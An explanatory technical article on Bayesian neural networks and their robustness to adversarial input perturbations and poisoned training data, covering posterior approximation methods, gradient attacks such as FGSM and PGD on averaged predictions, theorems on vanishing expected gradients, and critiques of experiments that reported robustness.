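# Bayesian neural networks under adversarial perturbations and poisoned data

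## How a Bayesian neural network predicts and what an attacker can change

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights follow a probability distribution learned in training, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. The BNN predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks drawn from this distribution. How much those outputs differ for an input is a measure of how uncertain the answer remains given the training data.

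Attackers can interfere with a BNN, as with any neural network, by slightly altering an input at prediction time so that the network gets it wrong, or by tampering with the training data so that the network learns something it should not. From about 2017, several research groups reported that BNNs cope well with slightly altered inputs without any special defence. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined the public code behind four of those groups' papers, found mistakes in the experiments, and saw no meaningful robustness once they had fixed them. Other researchers try to prove robustness for a particular network and input, or to train networks to be robust.

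Nearly all of this work uses small networks and small datasets, usually MNIST (28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing in the same format) and CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes). These results may not carry over to large models.

### From prior to prediction

A network has weights $w$ and is trained on a set $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs $x_i$ paired with labels $y_i$. Bayesian training starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution that expresses which weights seem plausible before any data arrive. The prior is usually a wide Gaussian centred on zero, chosen mainly for convenience. Which functions a given prior over weights favours is still an open problem, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, 2021).

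The likelihood is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the labels in the training set. If the examples are independent given the weights, it is a product with one factor per example:

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)=\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$$

In classification each factor is the network's softmax output for the correct class (the softmax function turns the scores of the last layer into probabilities that sum to one). Bayes' rule then combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over the weights after the training data have come in:

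$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) point out in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that, with a Gaussian prior, finding the most probable $w$ under the posterior amounts to standard training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A BNN also keeps the rest of the posterior distribution.

One draw from the posterior is one ordinary network, a posterior sample. For a new input $x$, weighting every possible network by its posterior probability gives the posterior predictive distribution:

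$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw$$

Nobody can solve this integral for a real network, so one draws $M$ posterior samples and takes the mean of their outputs, the averaged prediction:

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

A BNN chooses the class with the highest probability averaged over its weight samples. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, link this rule to a loss that counts every mistake equally. For regression with squared error, the decision is the mean output. To change the decision, an attacker therefore has to change the average, regardless of how individual samples change.

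### Approximating the posterior

The term $p(\mathcal{D})$ is an integral over every setting of the weights, which is intractable for networks of useful size. Every BNN in an experiment is therefore an approximation, and it matters which approximation the experimenters used.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the reference method. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose valleys are regions of high posterior probability. HMC gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, then accepts or rejects the end point as the next sample. If it runs for long enough, it yields samples from the exact posterior, but each step needs a gradient over the whole training set. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports running HMC on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 with 512 of Google's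 TPU processors. A single sample took 70,248 steps, and the whole run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

Mean-field variational inference gives up exactness for speed. It picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$, usually an independent Gaussian for every weight, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions that is zero when they coincide. Minimising it comes down to minimising

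$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big]$$

where the first term holds $q$ near the prior and the second rewards a good fit to the data. Bayes by Backprop, the algorithm of Blundell and colleagues, draws random noise $\eta$, sets $w=\mu+\sigma\eta$ for each weight, and updates the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ by gradient descent. It doubles the number of parameters and works with small batches of data. The price is a posterior with a single peak and no correlations between weights.

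Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout switches off random units of the network during training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that training this way approximately fits the posterior of a related probabilistic model, a deep Gaussian process. To predict, one leaves dropout on, runs the same input through the network several times and averages the results. Any network already trained with dropout becomes a BNN this way without retraining.

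*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduces SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the standard training algorithm) passes through under a modified learning-rate schedule. Maddox and colleagues found that SWAG matches the shape of the true posterior, but Wicker calls it "a fairly harsh approximation to Bayesian learning principles".

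Function-space variational inference works with distributions over functions because predictions depend on the function a network computes, and a sensible prior is easier to state for functions than for weights. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, replace the KL divergence between weight distributions with one between the distributions of outputs those weights produce. This divergence is also intractable, so they approximate the network as linear in its weights around their mean, which makes the outputs at any finite set of inputs Gaussian. They then compute the divergence on a few randomly drawn sets of inputs and keep the largest value, an estimator they describe as crude. With this method, the prior can specify high uncertainty far from the training data.

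All of these methods except HMC scale to networks of ordinary size. Izmailov and colleagues provide the best measurements of how close some of these methods come to the exact posterior. They compared each method's CIFAR-10 predictions with those of HMC, and repeated the test on images degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions.

| Method | Accuracy | Same top class as HMC | Distance from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
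|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one chain against two others) | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

The distance is the total variation between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over test images, and is zero when the predictions are identical. Stochastic-gradient samplers are related to HMC but use small batches of data and need less computation. A deep ensemble is a set of ordinary networks (here 50) that start from different random weights. Many researchers do not consider it Bayesian, but its predictions are closer to HMC's than those of mean-field inference are. This comparison did not include dropout, SWAG or function-space inference.

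HMC has the best clean accuracy but does worst on corrupted images (last column), slightly behind even a single ordinary network. This is a reason to doubt that better inference brings robustness in general. It does not settle the adversarial question, because random corruption differs from a perturbation that an attacker has optimised.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An averaged prediction near 50–50 can arise because each posterior sample is unsure, or because the samples are sure of different things. Entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for an even spread over the classes, separates the two cases:

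$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y\mid x,w)]\big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p(y\mid x,w))\big]}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}}+\underbrace{I(y;w)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The left side is the predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of each weight sample's prediction, which reflects noise in the data. The second term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would learn about the label by finding out which weights are right. It measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to not knowing the right weights.

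Suppose three posterior samples give the class "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and "dog" is the only alternative. The average is 0.6, so the BNN predicts "cat". Its predictive entropy is $-0.6\log_2 0.6-0.4\log_2 0.4\approx0.971$ bits, close to the maximum of 1. The samples' own entropies are 0.469, 0.722 and 0.469 bits, with a mean of 0.553. The mutual information is the predictive entropy minus this mean, or 0.418 bits. If all three samples gave "cat" a probability of 0.6, the average and predictive entropy would be the same, but the mutual information would be zero.

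The example also shows that an attacker may need to change only one sample's prediction. Lowering the second sample's probability for "cat" from 0.8 to 0.4 brings the average to 0.47 and flips the decision to "dog", even though the first sample still gives "cat" 0.9. Driving all three probabilities down to 0.1 helps the attacker more, because it also lowers the predictive entropy to 0.469 bits and the mutual information to zero. By both measures, the BNN then appears more certain than it did on the clean picture, although its answer is wrong.

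### Perturbing the input

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model's output becomes wrong or unsafe. The perturbation set $T$ defines "slightly" by specifying all the inputs the attacker may choose. Researchers define $T$ as all inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$, because nobody has a formula for the ideal set, which would contain every input that looks the same to a person. The most common distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual values of $\epsilon$ are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10.

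The attacker then looks for the point in $T$ with the highest loss $L$, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label $y$. For a BNN the attack should target the averaged prediction:

$$\max_{x'\in T}\;L\big(\bar p(x'),y\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) tackles this with a single step:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\bar p(x),y)\big)$$

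The sign comes from a linear approximation. If the loss were linear in the input, an attacker would raise it most by shifting every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. The loss would then rise by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. With 784 pixels, an average absolute gradient of 0.01 and $\epsilon=0.1$, it would rise by about 0.78, which more than halves the probability of the correct class.

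Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_T\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\bar p(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\Pi_T$ moves any point that has left the perturbation set back to the nearest point inside it. Wicker writes the step with the raw gradient, but under an $\ell_\infty$ limit attacks usually use its sign. Forty steps take forty times as much computation as FGSM, and against a BNN each step also needs several posterior samples to estimate the average. Feng and colleagues found that ten samples per step were enough.

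Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack. It depends on the attack and on $\epsilon$. In an MNIST experiment by Feng and colleagues, a BNN with function-space inference had a robust accuracy of 42% under FGSM but 0.6% under PGD at the same $\epsilon$. High robust accuracy can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak, because neither FGSM nor PGD is guaranteed to find an adversarial example when one exists. Ruling out adversarial examples requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers the whole perturbation set.

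### What the attacker knows and touches

Computing these gradients requires considerable access to the model. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the whole model and, for a BNN, can draw samples from its posterior. The adversary doesn't need to know which samples the defender will draw, because the two averages nearly agree if both sides average over enough samples. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture or the training data, but not the learned posterior. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be full class probabilities or just the final label. Papers differ on where gray-box ends and black-box begins, so it is worth checking what access a given paper allowed.

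Evasion attacks such as FGSM and PGD change the input $x$ at prediction time and leave the training data and the posterior unchanged. A poisoning attack changes $\mathcal{D}$ before training. The likelihood has one factor per training example, so deleting an example removes its factor and adding a second copy squares it. This shifts the posterior, which can change predictions even on clean inputs. Statisticians have worried about accidental data contamination since about 1960. Wicker recounts an early result in which two contaminated points among 1,000 were enough to spoil classical estimates.

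### Why people hoped for robustness

Researchers hoped that BNNs would resist evasion attacks for two reasons. First, an attacker has to fool the average of many networks at once, and if those networks are sensitive in different directions, a perturbation that hurts one may do little to another. In an idealised limit, the expected gradient, which is the average of the samples' loss gradients with respect to the input, even vanishes. Second, many researchers suspected that adversarial examples lie away from the training data, where posterior samples ought to disagree, so a BNN could use its uncertainty to flag such inputs and decline to answer. Wicker also reports the suggestion that a model free to abstain might escape theorems showing that robust learning is impossible for ordinary networks. Both arguments depend on the posterior samples failing in different ways, which is far from certain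 because they share an architecture and training data.

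## Why averaging over weights was expected to remove the attacker's gradient

FGSM and PGD both follow a gradient, so neither would have a direction to follow if averaging over the posterior cancelled that gradient, even if an attacker could fool each posterior sample separately. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that this happens in an idealised limit. The same six authors gave a fuller proof in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025), where they treat the key step of the earlier paper as a conjecture and prove it for a special case.

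Both papers concern the expected gradient, which in symbols is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[\nabla_x L(x,w)\big]$$

The 2020 theorem puts this average at zero for almost every input $x$ that the data distribution can produce. It rests on four assumptions:

- The inputs lie on a smooth surface inside the input space, called the data manifold. Most arrays of 784 pixel values look like static, so images of digits fill only a thin part of the space.
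- The training set is unlimited and covers the whole surface.
- The network is so wide that it can represent any function it needs, and training brings the loss to zero.
- The posterior is exact, and the prior does not favour any of the networks that fit the data equally well.

### Along the surface and off it

The argument splits the gradient into a part along the data surface and a part perpendicular to it. If a posterior sample fits the data perfectly everywhere on the surface, its loss is constant at zero there, so the part of the gradient along the surface is also zero.

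Gradient attacks on such a network therefore need directions that leave the surface. Real image data have many such directions. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found that 95% of the variance lies in 153 of 784 directions for MNIST and 216 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

The training data do not constrain the network off the surface. Suppose one posterior sample has slope $v$ at $x$ in the off-surface directions. Carbone and colleagues add a smooth function that is zero on the surface and changes this slope to $-v$. A wide enough network can represent the result. Both networks give the same outputs on the data, so they have the same likelihood and, under an uninformative prior, the same posterior density, and their off-surface slopes at $x$ cancel in the average over weights.

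This shows that every network has a mirror image, which is not enough to prove the theorem. Networks with slope $v$ could still have more total posterior probability than networks with slope $-v$, and then the average would not be zero. Bortolussi and colleagues state that the two groups must also have equal total probability.

The loss gradient is also a poor test of whether averaging removes the attacker's gradient, because at exactly zero loss it vanishes even for a single network. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is the gradient of the network's output multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. A loss that cannot be negative is at its minimum when it equals zero, so this derivative is zero. An attacker can follow the output gradient instead, so it matters whether averaging cancels that gradient. The proof in the extended version is about the output.

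### The proof through Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel $K(x,x')$ specifies how strongly the values at $x$ and $x'$ vary together. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that a random network with one hidden layer approaches a GP as the layer widens, and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends this to deep networks. The output is a sum of many independent contributions, so the central limit theorem applies. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that this requires weight priors with finite variance.

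An attacker faces the posterior, which Neal's result about the prior does not cover. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proved that the exact posterior of a wide BNN converges to the posterior of the limiting GP. The usual likelihoods for regression and classification meet the conditions of this proof, according to *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (2021).

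Bortolussi and colleagues can therefore work with the GP, whose average prediction has a formula. In regression it is a weighted sum of kernels, one for each training input:

$$m(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ depend on the training data but not on $x$. Now assume that the data surface is a linear subspace, meaning a flat plane through the origin, and let $v$ be a direction at right angles to it. If the kernel is a function of the dot product, $K(x,x_i)=g(x\cdot x_i)$, its slope in direction $v$ is

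$$g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i)=0$$

because every training input lies in the plane and $v$ is perpendicular to the plane. Each term of the sum is flat in direction $v$, so the average prediction is flat as well. The kernel of a fully connected BNN also depends on the length of $x$, which adds a term containing $v\cdot x$. That term is zero only if $x$ itself lies in the plane, so the result holds for points on the surface and nowhere else.

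This proof works for a training set of any size and does not require zero loss. With finite data there may still be a gradient along the surface. For classification the posterior is no longer Gaussian, but its mean is again a weighted sum of kernels, and the same argument applies.

This argument assumes that the surface is flat. On a curved surface, a direction perpendicular to the surface at $x$ is generally not perpendicular to it elsewhere, so the terms no longer vanish. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately when only nearby training points influence a prediction, but they do not prove it.

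### A linear example

Take a model with two input features and output $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with a Gaussian prior $N(0,1)$ on each weight. Suppose $x_2=0$ in every training example. Then $w_2x_2$ is always zero during training, so the likelihood does not depend on $w_2$, and the posterior of $w_2$ is still $N(0,1)$.

The same thing happens in real networks. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov et al., 2021) proves that the first-layer weights of a fully connected BNN keep their Gaussian prior along any direction in which the training inputs do not vary. MNIST has such directions because some pixels near the border are black in every image.

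In the example, each posterior sample has slope $w_2$ in the $x_2$ direction, typically about 1 in size. The average slope is zero, so the averaged output stays the same however far the attacker moves $x_2$. The variance of the samples' outputs, $\mathrm{Var}(w_1)\,x_1^2+x_2^2$, grows as $x_2$ moves away from zero. If the model is a classifier that passes $f$ through a sigmoid, and $w_1x_1$ is 2 in every sample, the averaged probability of the correct class is 0.88 at $x_2=0$ and about 0.65 at $x_2=5$. As $x_2$ grows further, the probability approaches 0.5 but never crosses it. The BNN therefore keeps the right decision and becomes less confident, as its supporters hoped.

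In practice, a defender has finitely many samples. With 10, the mean of $w_2$ is random, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$. An attacker who knows the samples can compute this mean and shift $x_2$ in the harmful direction. Shifting one feature does little harm, but an image may have 100 such features. Shifting each by 0.1 in its harmful direction changes the averaged output by about 2.5, enough to turn an output of 2 negative. With 1,000 samples, the change falls to about 0.25. If the defender draws fresh samples for every prediction, the attack does no better than random noise, because the new means are independent of the old ones.

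FGSM is well suited to exploiting the small gradients that remain after averaging because, as Carbone and colleagues note, a tiny gradient with a meaningful sign can still produce an effective attack.

The example also suggests that infinite width is not essential. Consider a fully connected BNN trained on data in a linear subspace, with an exact posterior and independent Gaussian priors of equal variance on the first-layer weights. The components of these weights perpendicular to the subspace keep their symmetric prior and are independent of all other weights. At a point on the subspace, the perpendicular slope of a network sampled from the posterior is a sum of these components, each multiplied by a factor that does not depend on them. The average slope in these directions is therefore zero at any width.

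In the preprint of the extended version, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) measured how much gradient remains in practice. They trained networks with one hidden layer on a curve-fitting problem whose inputs lie on the line $x_1=x_2$, then averaged the slope away from the line over 70 points on it.

| Training method | 16 neurons | 64 neurons | 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, assumed noise 0.4 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.013 |
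| HMC, assumed noise 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| One ordinary network (SGD) | 0.434 | 0.261 | 0.123 |

The slopes along the line were all between 1.2 and 1.6. The off-surface gradient is much smaller with HMC than with SGD, but it is not zero. An exact posterior would give zero in every HMC cell, so the remainder presumably comes from imperfect sampling. Wider ordinary networks also have smaller off-surface gradients, without any averaging.

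### What a zero gradient leaves open

The averaged output of a linear model is flat everywhere off the surface, but this is not generally true of networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero. One example is a unit with output $\max(0,\,1+w_2x_2)$, where $w_2$ again follows $N(0,1)$. At $x_2=0$ the output is 1 in every sample and the average slope is zero. As $x_2$ increases, the output reaches zero and stays there in some samples but keeps rising in others, so the average rises to 1.08 at $x_2=1$ and 1.40 at $x_2=2$. If the decision changes when the average passes 1.3, then $x_2=2$ is an adversarial example, although the gradient at the starting point is exactly zero.

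FGSM would have no gradient to follow here. But at $x_2=1$ the slope of the average is 0.24, so an attack that begins with a random step off the surface would have one. Izmailov and colleagues show more generally that the averaged prediction of a ReLU BNN depends on how far the input is from the subspace. The theorem therefore rules out only first-order attacks that start from a point on the surface. How far the decision holds depends on the curvature of the averaged prediction, which the theorem does not cover.

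It is also unclear whether averaging has an advantage over ordinary training in the off-surface directions. Standard training with weight decay is meant to find the single most probable network under the posterior, which has its unused weights at zero, so those directions don't affect its output. BNNs keep random weights there, which can lower their accuracy. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the HMC network had an accuracy of 44%, against 69% for the single network. Izmailov and colleagues trace this loss of accuracy to the same untrained weights whose slopes cancel in the theorem, although pixelation is not an adversarial attack.

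Ordinary networks are vulnerable off the surface when nothing pulls the unused weights to zero. Melamed and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks trained without weight decay on data in a linear subspace. Gradient descent never changes the weight components perpendicular to the data, so these keep their random starting values. With high probability the off-surface gradient is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

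where $k/m$ is the share of neurons active at the input and $\ell/d$ the share of directions perpendicular to the data. If half the neurons are active and 80% of the directions are unused, this comes to about 0.45. A large gradient does not by itself guarantee an adversarial example, so they also proved separately that small label-flipping perturbations exist, for networks that are narrow compared with the number of unused directions. Smaller starting weights or sufficiently strong weight decay made the networks more robust. Weight decay thus offers a cheaper way to remove the gradient that Bayesian averaging is supposed to cancel.

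Width and a perfect fit to the training data do not make a network robust by themselves either. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) analyses infinitely wide networks in a regime where training behaves like regression with a fixed kernel. The smallest-norm solution that fits the training data exactly has diverging adversarial risk, and early stopping is needed to control it.

The theorem's assumptions all fail to some degree in practice. Training sets and networks are finite, and image data are not flat and do not lie exactly on a thin surface. PGD leaves the surface with its first step. Inference is approximate, and some approximations lack the mechanism altogether. Izmailov and colleagues describe SWAG and dropout as close relatives of training a single network, which does not keep the prior's spread in unused directions. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge having "no rigorous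 diagnostics" for how close a given BNN is to the limit. The guarantee also covers only attacks that use gradients. Both papers present image experiments as evidence that ordinary BNNs are close enough to the limit. Feng and colleagues dispute those experiments but not the analysis of the infinite limit.

### Idealised models without adversarial examples

An earlier argument, from Gal and Smith's *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018), relied on uncertainty instead of gradients. They proved that a model has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. Their definition of an adversarial example is narrower than the usual one because the model must be confident on both the original and the altered input while giving them different classes. They also count meaningless images that receive a confident label. Confidence means a probability above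 $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a threshold such as 0.1, not the size of a perturbation.

One condition is that the model fits the training data perfectly and has every invariance of the data built in. For example, if shifting a picture never changes its true label, shifting it must never change the model's output, so a single training image covers all its shifted versions. The other condition is that epistemic uncertainty rises fast enough away from the training data. Because the model's output is continuous, each training point and each of its transformed versions has a ball around it in which the prediction stays confident and correct. Outside all of these balls, the mutual information between label and weights must exceed the entropy of a prediction with probability $\epsilon$, which is 0.469 bits for $\epsilon=0.1$.

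The proof then has two cases. Inside a ball, the confident prediction is right. Outside every ball, the predictive entropy is at least as large as the mutual information, so the averaged probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and the model is not confident. Therefore, no input can be adversarial.

The theorem relies heavily on its conditions. Requiring uncertainty to rise in time comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the proof sets no minimum size for the balls. If they are tiny, an attacker can push an image out of its ball with an invisible change. The model's confidence is then low, which satisfies the theorem, but its most probable class may still be wrong. Gal and Smith state that they have not proved that such a BNN exists. Bortolussi and colleagues add that it is unclear how to check whether an architecture has all the symmetries of real data.

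To test whether a real BNN comes close, Gal and Smith built a synthetic version of MNIST from a generative model with two hidden coordinates, so they knew the probability density of every image. The uncertainty of a BNN trained with HMC tracked this density closely. An iterative attack with a maximum perturbation of 0.1 changed the BNN's label for 14% of images, and random noise of the same size changed it for 10%. For an ordinary network, the figures were 52% and 3%. However, the attack drew one new posterior sample for each gradient, which is weaker than attacking the averaged prediction. Dropout failed the uncertainty condition because it had "holes" far from the data where its confidence was unjustified.

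### Adversarial spheres

The data surface of real images has no exact definition, so arguments about it are hard to test. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) introduces a dataset whose surface is defined exactly. Its inputs lie on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and each input's label is the sphere it lies on. An attacker who can move a point only along its own sphere never changes the true label, so any misclassification is unambiguously an error.

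The dataset also differs from the flat case of Bortolussi and colleagues. The direction perpendicular to a sphere is radial, and the radius determines the class. The averaged prediction of any accurate model must change between radii 1 and 1.3, so its gradient must be nonzero somewhere in between.

*Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (Bekasov and Murray, 2018) used 500 dimensions and only 1,000 training points. The model was logistic regression on the squared coordinates, which is simple enough for accurate Bayesian inference but is not a neural network. The correct solution gives all 500 squared coordinates the same weight, whereas a model trained on 1,000 points has uneven weights. This unevenness hardly matters for a random test point, whose length is spread over all coordinates, but an attacker can concentrate the length on the coordinates whose weights are furthest off.

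Bekasov and Murray searched each sphere for the point with the highest probability of the wrong class. They then evaluated that point using a second set of samples obtained in the same way.

| Method | Average confidence on normal points | Wrong-class probability under attack | Same point, fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single most probable model | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
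| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Same, with a prior that favours equal weights | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

The single model made fewer than one error per 100,000 normal points but still gave a wrong answer a probability close to 1 under attack. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods that includes HMC, lowered that probability to 0.558, so the decision was still wrong but had low confidence. Fresh samples classified the same point correctly, so part of the attack had exploited the particular 1,000 samples in use, as in the linear example. The Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the most probable weights, avoided confident errors only because all its predictions had low confidence.

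A bootstrap ensemble, which trains each member on a random resample of the training set, barely helped. Newly trained members made the same mistake, so the members share weak spots. Carbone and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of variety in directions that leave the data surface. That explanation fits poorly, because Bekasov and Murray's attack never leaves the data surface, which is a sphere. The attack exploits the shortage of training data along that surface, which the 2020 theorem rules out by assuming unlimited data.

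The best result came from a prior under which the 500 weights are likely to be close to one another. This is a soft form of the invariance that Gal and Smith require. A fully rotation-invariant model would need only one training point from each sphere. Bekasov and Murray chose the prior because they already knew the problem's symmetry, but nobody can write down the corresponding prior for photographs.

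## Gradient attacks on the averaged prediction

The vanishing-gradient theorem concerns the expected gradient of the loss, but a BNN's output is its averaged prediction, and the loss of that average has a different gradient. In the best-known image experiments supporting BNN robustness, the attacks followed the expected gradient. The reported robustness largely disappeared when Feng and colleagues corrected this and several other faults in the attacks.

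### The loss of the average and the average of the loss

Write $p_m$ for the probability that posterior sample $m$ gives to the true class and $L_m=-\log p_m$ for its loss. The expected gradient, estimated from $M$ samples, gives every sample the same weight:

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla_x L_m$$

An attack on the averaged prediction raises $-\log\bar p$ instead, where $\bar p$ is the mean of the $p_m$. Because $\nabla_x p_m=-p_m\nabla_x L_m$, the gradient becomes

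$$\nabla_x(-\log\bar p)=\frac{\sum_m p_m\,\nabla_x L_m}{\sum_m p_m}$$

This is a weighted mean of the same gradients, with each sample weighted in proportion to the probability it gives the true class. A sample that is already badly wrong gets little weight, which makes sense because the attacker has almost nothing left to gain from it. The expected gradient gives such a sample the same weight as any other, and its gradient is often the largest because the logarithmic loss is steepest where the probability is low.

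In some cases the two gradients point in opposite directions. Suppose sample A gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and sample B gives it 0.01. Brightening one pixel raises the logit of the true class (its log-odds) at a rate of 1 in sample A and lowers it at a rate of 1 in sample B. A sample's loss changes at $-(1-p_m)$ times the rate of its logit, so the loss gradients are $-0.1$ for A and $+0.99$ for B. Their plain mean is about $+0.45$, which tells the attacker to brighten the pixel. The weighted mean is

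$$\frac{0.9\times(-0.1)+0.01\times0.99}{0.9+0.01}\approx-0.09$$

so an attack on the averaged prediction darkens it. With $\epsilon=0.3$ and constant logit slopes, the two choices lead to these values:

| | Pixel darker by 0.3 | Original | Pixel brighter by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-class probability, sample A | 0.870 | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| True-class probability, sample B | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
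| Averaged prediction | 0.442 | 0.455 | 0.466 |
| Loss of the average | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Average of the losses | 2.22 | 2.36 | 2.49 |

Brightening the pixel raises the average of the losses, but only by making sample B even more wrong, and at the same time the BNN becomes more confident in the correct class.

The two gradients coincide when all samples give the true class the same probability, and they can differ more as the samples disagree. An attack along the expected gradient therefore tends to be weakest against the most varied posteriors, and this variation is also what was supposed to protect a BNN. An ordinary network has only one set of weights, so its two gradients are identical. A comparison that uses the expected gradient thus weakens the attack on the BNN but not the attack on the ordinary network.

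An attacker has to estimate either gradient from a finite number of samples. The gradient of $-\log\bar p$ is a ratio of two posterior averages, and replacing both with sample means gives a biased estimate, as Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) note in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. They remove the bias by combining estimates from randomly chosen sample sizes. The bias isn't a problem for FGSM and PGD against a known label, because these attacks use only the sign of the gradient, and dividing by the single positive number $\bar p$ doesn't change that sign. It does matter when the attacker wants to steer the whole predictive distribution towards a target, because every possible output then has its own denominator.

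In regression, an attacker can target the average prediction directly. Arce and colleagues trained a BNN with three hidden neurons to predict the quality of white wines from 11 chemical measurements. In their scenario, a winery misreports the measurements so that a rating agency overrates its wine. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5 raised the expected quality from about 1.4 to the target of 3. A one-step attack needed a larger perturbation and was less stable.

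### The image experiments that suggested robustness

Carbone and colleagues define FGSM and PGD for BNNs by the expected gradient, as in their theorem. They trained one network with HMC (two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons) and one with variational inference (three layers of 512). Both reached about 95% accuracy on clean MNIST images. They attacked 500 test images with $\epsilon=0.1$ and 250 posterior samples, using 15 steps for PGD. Robust accuracy under PGD was 97.0% for the HMC network and 93.8% for the variational one. On FashionMNIST, it was 82.6% for HMC and 91.6% for variational inference.

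As a control, they also shifted every pixel by $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ at random. This noise reduced the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to 85.0%, and it lowered accuracy more than PGD did in three of the four combinations of dataset and inference method. They took this as a sign that averaging had left the gradient attacks without a useful gradient. But the noise stays inside the same perturbation set as PGD, so PGD had missed errors on at least 12% of the MNIST images, and the HMC network's robust accuracy on MNIST was at most 85%.

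PGD also did worse than FGSM, its one-step version, in some cases. On FashionMNIST, FGSM brought the variational network down to 83.4%, compared with 91.6% for PGD. Results like these are typical of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give the attacker no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Such a model is not robust, because another attack, or the same attack with better gradients, can still find those examples.

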